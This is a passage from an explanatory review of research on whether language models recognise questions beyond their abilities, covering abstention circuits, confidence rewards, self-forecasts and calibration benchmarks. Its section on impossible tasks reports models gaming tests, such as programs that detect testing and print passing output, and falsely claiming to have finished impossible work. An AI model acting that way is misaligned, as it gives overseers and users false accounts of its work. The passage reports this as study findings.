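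Before a model writes its first token, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

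This difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions. On average, it was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions lacked an answer. But the difference was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

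Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable dial to each of a model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and to the blocks that process each position separately. They tuned the dials to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. Then they applied pressure to turn every dial up, and separately to turn every dial down. They identified the responsible parts as those whose dials resisted the pressure. These made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's parts, with a median of 5.2%.

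The parts of a model that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. The push towards an answer builds through about 80% of the network, even when the model finally abstains. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the later push towards abstaining is often too weak to reverse this. When they amplified the abstaining parts by up to three times, wrong decisions to answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying those parts a thousandfold did not eliminate wrong decisions to answer.

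When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that favour answering, the models answered more often. They switched from abstaining to answering in 31.7% of decisions, and the other way in only 3.4%. They also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The removed parts seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, so describing them as a push towards answering is too simple.

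The information was still useful. A small network trained to read these parts made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own leaning, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen other parts averaged about 69%, so the gain came from the choice of parts. The improvement was smaller on two unfamiliar sets of questions, 6.9 points.

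Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as the evaluator's question. The prompt contains all the necessary information, and the product determines the digit. A mechanism that detects missing information might therefore treat the question as answerable. It is an open question whether the same parts respond when a computation is too long.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

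Another approach is to change what training rewards. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to add a Brier term to the reward, so that a model earns more when its stated confidence is accurate. A simple version gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability *a* and the model states *s*, the expected reward is

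*a* − [(*s* − *a*)<sup>2</sup> + *a*(1 − *a*)] = *a*<sup>2</sup> − (*s* − *a*)<sup>2</sup>.

The best choice is *s* = *a*, which earns *a*<sup>2</sup>. Because *a*<sup>2</sup> rises with *a*, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier term alone, the model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. On the evaluator's question, "7, with 25% confidence" earns 0.06 on average, while "7, with 97% confidence" earns −0.46.

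Other methods train models to decide when to abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe two earlier examples. R-Tuning trains a model on examples near the edge of what it seems to know, and TruthRL gives different rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors. Their own experiment compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show.

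They used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and stated a confidence threshold τ in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns 0, which is the confidence-target rule on a different scale. They trained the model with four variants of reinforcement learning, running each three times, and used either this reward or a version with a fixed penalty.

The selector was a second copy of the model, trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict whether the answer was right. Terven and colleagues adjusted its probabilities using separate questions and showed an answer only if its predicted probability of being right was above τ. They tested everything on 2,000 trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The table gives average results per 100 questions, with the numbers of right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

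| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 | −14.1 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 0.9 |
| Original model's own confidence as a filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 2.4 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 4.2 |

The selector gave nearly 11 more right answers per 100 questions than the filter, with about the same number of errors. But it still answered far fewer questions than the original model, making about 30 fewer errors and giving about 19 fewer right answers per 100 questions. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for errors is high enough, which it was at these thresholds.

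The comparisons between the reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive because their results varied a lot between runs. Terven and colleagues point out a weakness in the reward that may have contributed. Their training compares eight replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others' average. If all eight attempt an answer, raising the threshold τ from 65% to 85% lowers every score by 0.2, so the differences between scores stay the same. The penalty can therefore teach a model to abstain only if it sometimes abstains already. A model that always names a digit for the evaluator's products would learn nothing from a higher threshold.

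The selector also did worse on unfamiliar questions. On 500 questions from another set, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, and it scored slightly below a policy of always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, where at most 15% should have been wrong, 34% were. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because they didn't exactly match a listed answer. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies from both sets and found 40 that the automatic marking had wrongly rejected. Correcting those barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia, and on the other set it still did no better than always abstaining.

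All of this tests factual recall. In the closest training experiment on calculation, by Chen and Li, the best method also separated answering from deciding what to show. However, their maths problems could be solved with a larger budget, unlike the 2,048-bit products.

A model trained on products of random primes would probably learn to state 25% for long products. It might rely only on length, and then it would also state 25% for a long number that is easy to factor.

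## Can models tell which questions are beyond them?

The length of the evaluator's products is a good guide to which ones a model can factor, but most hard questions aren't any longer than easy ones. To recognise those hard questions, a model needs some sense of what it can and can't do.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured two kinds of self-assessment in models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has already produced is correct. The researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to "(A)". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly.

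Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it became fairly well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test, the models chose it too rarely, and their accuracy and calibration got worse.

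To produce P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that would be right. They trained one version only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version's training included the school maths problems. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | Brier score, trivia training | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
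|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

After training only on trivia, the model could rank arithmetic questions well by how likely it was to get them right, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate until it trained on arithmetic too. On story completion, it gave almost every question a low probability. Broader training made its probabilities for the school maths problems more accurate, but they went from mostly too low to too high.

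A model could give accurate P(IK) forecasts by judging how hard a question is for anyone, without knowing its own limits. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Each model's forecasts averaged 46% or 48%, depending on the model, on trivia questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only the other got right. So the forecasts contained a little information about the particular model.

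A model's confidence in an answer it has given may be a better guide to whether the answer is right than a forecast it makes beforehand. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 12B compared or categorised simple visual stimuli, its confidence in an answer predicted whether the answer was right, even among stimuli of about the same difficulty.

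P(IK) can also be high when a model knows nothing. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random. Similarly, a random guess at the last digit of the smaller prime would be right 25% of the time.

### One hundred open conjectures

In the most demanding recent test of success forecasts, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They asked for half to be little known and half fairly well known. The model had to pick problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. It then stated its chance for each.

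The list dates from August 12, 2026. Until September 1, models of the same family worked on all 100 problems with web search, numerical and symbolic computation, and saved files. A separate copy checked each claimed solution.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model had found while compiling the list. The other five were badly posed. One was a conjecture about functions that satisfy a certain equation, and its wording allowed a number *a* in the equation to be zero. Every function satisfies the equation when *a* is zero, so the model easily found a counterexample. Its answer was correct for the question as written, but not for the one mathematicians intended.

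Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved 9, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error was 51.3 percentage points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10.3% every time would have scored about 0.093, but nobody knew the 10.3% figure in advance. The exclusions made little difference to the Brier score, which was 0.346 on all 100 problems.

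The forecasts were more useful for ranking problems. The AUROC was 0.714, so a problem the model solved had a higher forecast than one it didn't about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. But that is only nine successes, and some were closely related, with one argument settling two problems and another settling three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance.

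Unequal effort could also have improved the ranking. Khaitan and colleagues don't specify how many tokens or attempts each problem received. If the model worked harder on problems it thought promising, it would have solved more of them even if it couldn't tell in advance which problems it was able to solve.

Lean has checked the proofs of the nine solutions, but most of these proofs assume some geometric facts because Lean's mathematical library lacks much of geometric analysis. To check that the formal statements matched the conjectures, one model translated them back into English and another compared the result with the source. These checks are substantial but could have missed an error, in which case the model solved fewer than nine and was more overconfident than it appears.

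The main limitation is that the model chose the problems and kept only those with forecasts of 50% or more. We therefore don't know whether it would have given 2% to a conjecture it had no hope of settling. The request for 100 problems may also have inflated the forecasts. If the model could find only 30 that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, it would have had to exaggerate its chances on others to reach 100. Almost half of the 87 forecasts were between 50% and 59%, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

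Selection doesn't entirely excuse the gap. A perfectly calibrated model solves 60% of the problems to which it gives 60%, whatever happens to the ones it left out. But a model whose forecasts are too high for some conjectures and too low for others could be right on average across the field and still look overconfident here, because the list would contain mostly conjectures with forecasts that were too high.

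The model judged its work more accurately after attempting the problems than before. Of the 92 problems still open when it made its forecasts, it produced answers to only 11, including two that exploited faulty wording. On most of the others it reported partial progress. Separate copies of the model checked its work, which may partly explain the improvement, since Khaitan and colleagues describe many cases in which the model's forecast had treated a plausible reduction of a problem as nearly a proof.

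All these figures are the model's forecasts of its own success, not its credences in the conjectures. For example, the model forecast an 85% chance that it would settle whether the regular pentagon has the lowest note among pentagonal drums of the same area, and it failed. A mathematician might be almost certain that the regular pentagon has the lowest note and still think a proof very unlikely this year. We can't tell from the study whether the model's credences in the conjectures were any good.

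### When someone else picks the tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut avoided the selection problem in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) by using an existing set of 1,140 programming tasks. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to forecast their success on each task, with reasoning switched off so that the models couldn't solve it first. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting, except that Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable.

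In another experiment, a model decided whether to accept each of nine contracts in turn. Each contract paid $1 for a program that worked and cost $1 for one that didn't, and the model could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting as many as before and roughly broke even. Even after nine contracts, all the models predicted success more than half the time.

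Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so most of their losses came from overconfidence. The stakes in the contracts were always $1, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would have become more cautious if failure had cost $10. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments by Moon and by Zong and colleagues, in which models responded poorly to changes in the penalty for errors.

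*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closer to showing how confidence changes as tasks get harder. The researchers tested GLM-5.2, a large model, and two models with about 9 billion parameters each. They used two sets of tasks that require typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software or configuring a server. The models made their forecasts from the task description alone.

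| Model | Success, easier set | Success, harder set | Overestimate, easier set | Overestimate, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 62.3% | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 31.5% | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 21.6% | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models had lower success rates on the harder set, and their forecasts fell by roughly 80% to 90% as much. They adjusted quite well to the change in difficulty, but their forecasts were much too high to begin with.

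Averages like these can hide large errors on single tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but when it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes.

Tests that more directly vary the amount of computation required provide less evidence about stated confidence. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that accuracy on arithmetic and sorting declines gradually as problems grow. Accuracy on Sudoku, and on placing chess queens so that none attacks another, stays fairly stable up to a certain size and then drops sharply. A model that judged its chances from slightly smaller puzzles would miss that drop. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked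 models to fill gaps in proofs and found accuracy near zero when the gaps were long and many axioms were available. Stronger models tended to be better calibrated.

In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), the probability a model assigned to its own answer fell from about 99% on simple addition to about 55% on complicated nested sums. The model was a diffusion language model, which can fill in the words of a reply in any order. These probabilities come from inside the model, which might report different figures if a user asked how sure it was.

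Longer reasoning can make a model more confident even when it still gets the question wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, so the calibration error on these questions equaled the average confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini between low and high effort, and by 2 for a Claude model.

These results suggest that models' confidence usually falls as their accuracy falls, but not far enough. Barkan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on multiple-choice questions in which models' forecasts changed less with difficulty than people's did. None of these experiments measures how a model's stated confidence changes as numbers become too hard for it to factor, although such a test would be easy to build.

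### Questions that are unknowable for another reason

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, including a category called "unknowable". The models stated their confidence in each answer, and the benchmark's Brier score is the squared error of that one figure. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

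Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is too few to represent people in general. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% of the questions right.

The 50 unknowable questions concern facts such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Such facts can't be worked out by computation, so these questions don't test whether models recognise computational limits.

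The models tended to state 25% on these questions, although they guessed right much more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say this underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence in most uses. The tendency suggests that many models can recognise a question that looks unanswerable and assign equal probability to each option. Doing the same on the evaluator's primes would give the right credence.

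The benchmark also has a mathematics category, on which nearly all the models did well and were well calibrated. In one question, the model must multiply the third decimal digit of √867, which is 4, by √456 and round the result to the nearest whole number, which gives 85. The benchmark therefore includes facts that models can't know, but no calculations that are far beyond them, such as factoring a 2,048-bit number.

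### Tasks that nobody can complete

Developers report some related tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. These tests give a model a task with no solution, such as writing a program that must satisfy contradictory requirements. A good reply would say that the task can't be done, but some models "hack" it, for example by writing a program that detects when it is being tested and prints whatever will pass.

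According to *Section 4a*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% of the time when a prompt told it not to. The prompt lowered the rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%, according to *Reward Hacking*, from the same set of notes.

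Progress hasn't been steady across developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that checks its work and "keeps going until it's done", which is useful only if the task can be done. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

These results are weak evidence about whether models recognise their limits. A model may notice that the requirements contradict each other and cheat anyway. Mythos Preview seems to have done this at least some of the time, because telling it not to cheat almost halved its cheating rate, even though the instruction gave no information about whether the task was possible. The tests mainly measure whether a model admits failure, and the impossible tasks are not determinable questions.

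### The consistent reasoning paradox

Mathematics also limits how well any program can recognise its own errors. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) consider an AI that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording of a problem, however long. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, they prove that it must give infinitely many wrong answers, even on problems that a more specialised program always gets right.

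In a simplified version of their medical example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, given one after the other. The first delivers 1/2 per second, the second delivers *a* per second, and the AI has to divide the time between them so that the patient finishes as soon as possible. The patient should get only the first treatment if *a* is below 1/2, and only the second if *a* is above 1/2. If *a* is exactly 1/2, every division takes two seconds, so they are all correct.

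A question can specify *a* in many ways, such as by writing "1/2" or by giving a program that computes *a* to any accuracy. If each value has only one permitted wording, the AI can memorise the wording for 1/2 and give any correct division when it appears. For any other wording, *a* can't be 1/2, so the AI computes *a* more and more accurately until it can tell which treatment is faster.

This strategy fails when every wording is allowed, because infinitely many programs compute 1/2 and the AI can't memorise them all. It may wait forever to see a difference, so if it must always answer, it has to commit to an answer at some point without having seen one.

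Anyone who has the AI's code can exploit this. They specify *a* with a program that runs the AI on this same question and gives closer and closer approximations to 1/2 until the AI answers. If the AI chooses only the first treatment, the program makes *a* slightly more than 1/2, and otherwise slightly less. The AI's answer is wrong either way. Giving the AI more time or memory doesn't help, because the program waits for its answer.

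Detecting the error can be even harder than solving the problem. Suppose a checker knows from a reliable source that giving only the first treatment is correct, but the AI answered that the patient should get only the second. The AI is also right if *a* is exactly 1/2, but wrong if *a* is slightly less. The checker may be unable to tell these cases apart, however accurately it computes *a*, so knowing one correct answer may not be enough to judge a different one. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even a checker that makes random choices can't do better than a coin toss on every input.

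An AI can avoid errors on these problems if it is allowed to reply "I don't know". It computes *a* until it sees a difference from 1/2 or reaches a time limit, and answers only if it has seen a difference. Every answer it gives is correct, and it can explain why. With enough time, it will answer for every value except exactly 1/2, where it always replies "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues prove that the time limit is necessary, because no program can recognise in advance every wording it will never be able to answer.

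### Does the paradox affect real models?

The errors that the theorem guarantees are unlikely to come up in ordinary use. The question the AI fails on contains a copy of the AI's code, so it is slightly longer than that code, by at most 3,300 characters if the code is in MATLAB. That is far more text than a large language model can read at once. Bastounis and colleagues reply that an AI as capable as people must in principle accept questions of any length, since a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a row of zeros ending in 1, however long the row. But no real person could scroll through a trillion digits, so the comparison is between an idealized AI and an idealized person.

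They also show ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, two chatbots from 2024, making mistakes on short versions of the medical problem. These examples illustrate the theorem but don't follow from it, and a better model could get all of them right.

The paradox does not apply to the evaluator's question. The paradox holds even with unlimited time, but an AI with unlimited time could factor the 2,048-bit number. Each product also has only one pair of prime factors, so a proposed pair is easy to check.

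Bastounis and colleagues rule out a checker that is right more than half the time on every input, including inputs designed to defeat it. Their conclusion that a human-level AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers is misleading if read as a claim about degrees of confidence. A model can still be 95% confident in each of a thousand answers and get about 950 right, even if someone could construct a question on which it always fails.

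Real models, though, can give different answers to the same problem when it is reworded. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, took a competition problem that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and rewrote it in seven equivalent ways. The model answered two versions correctly, gave the same wrong answer to three, and gave no usable answer to two. Displaying the equation before the question was enough to change the result.

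Bao and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changed when a maths problem was reworded. On two sets of 500 problems, they compared this with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.53, versus 0.26 and 0.24 for the model's uncertainty about each next token. Rewording also helped identify hard problems among those the model had answered correctly. An evaluator could use it to find questions near the edge of a model's ability without asking how confident the model is, but would miss questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer however they are worded.
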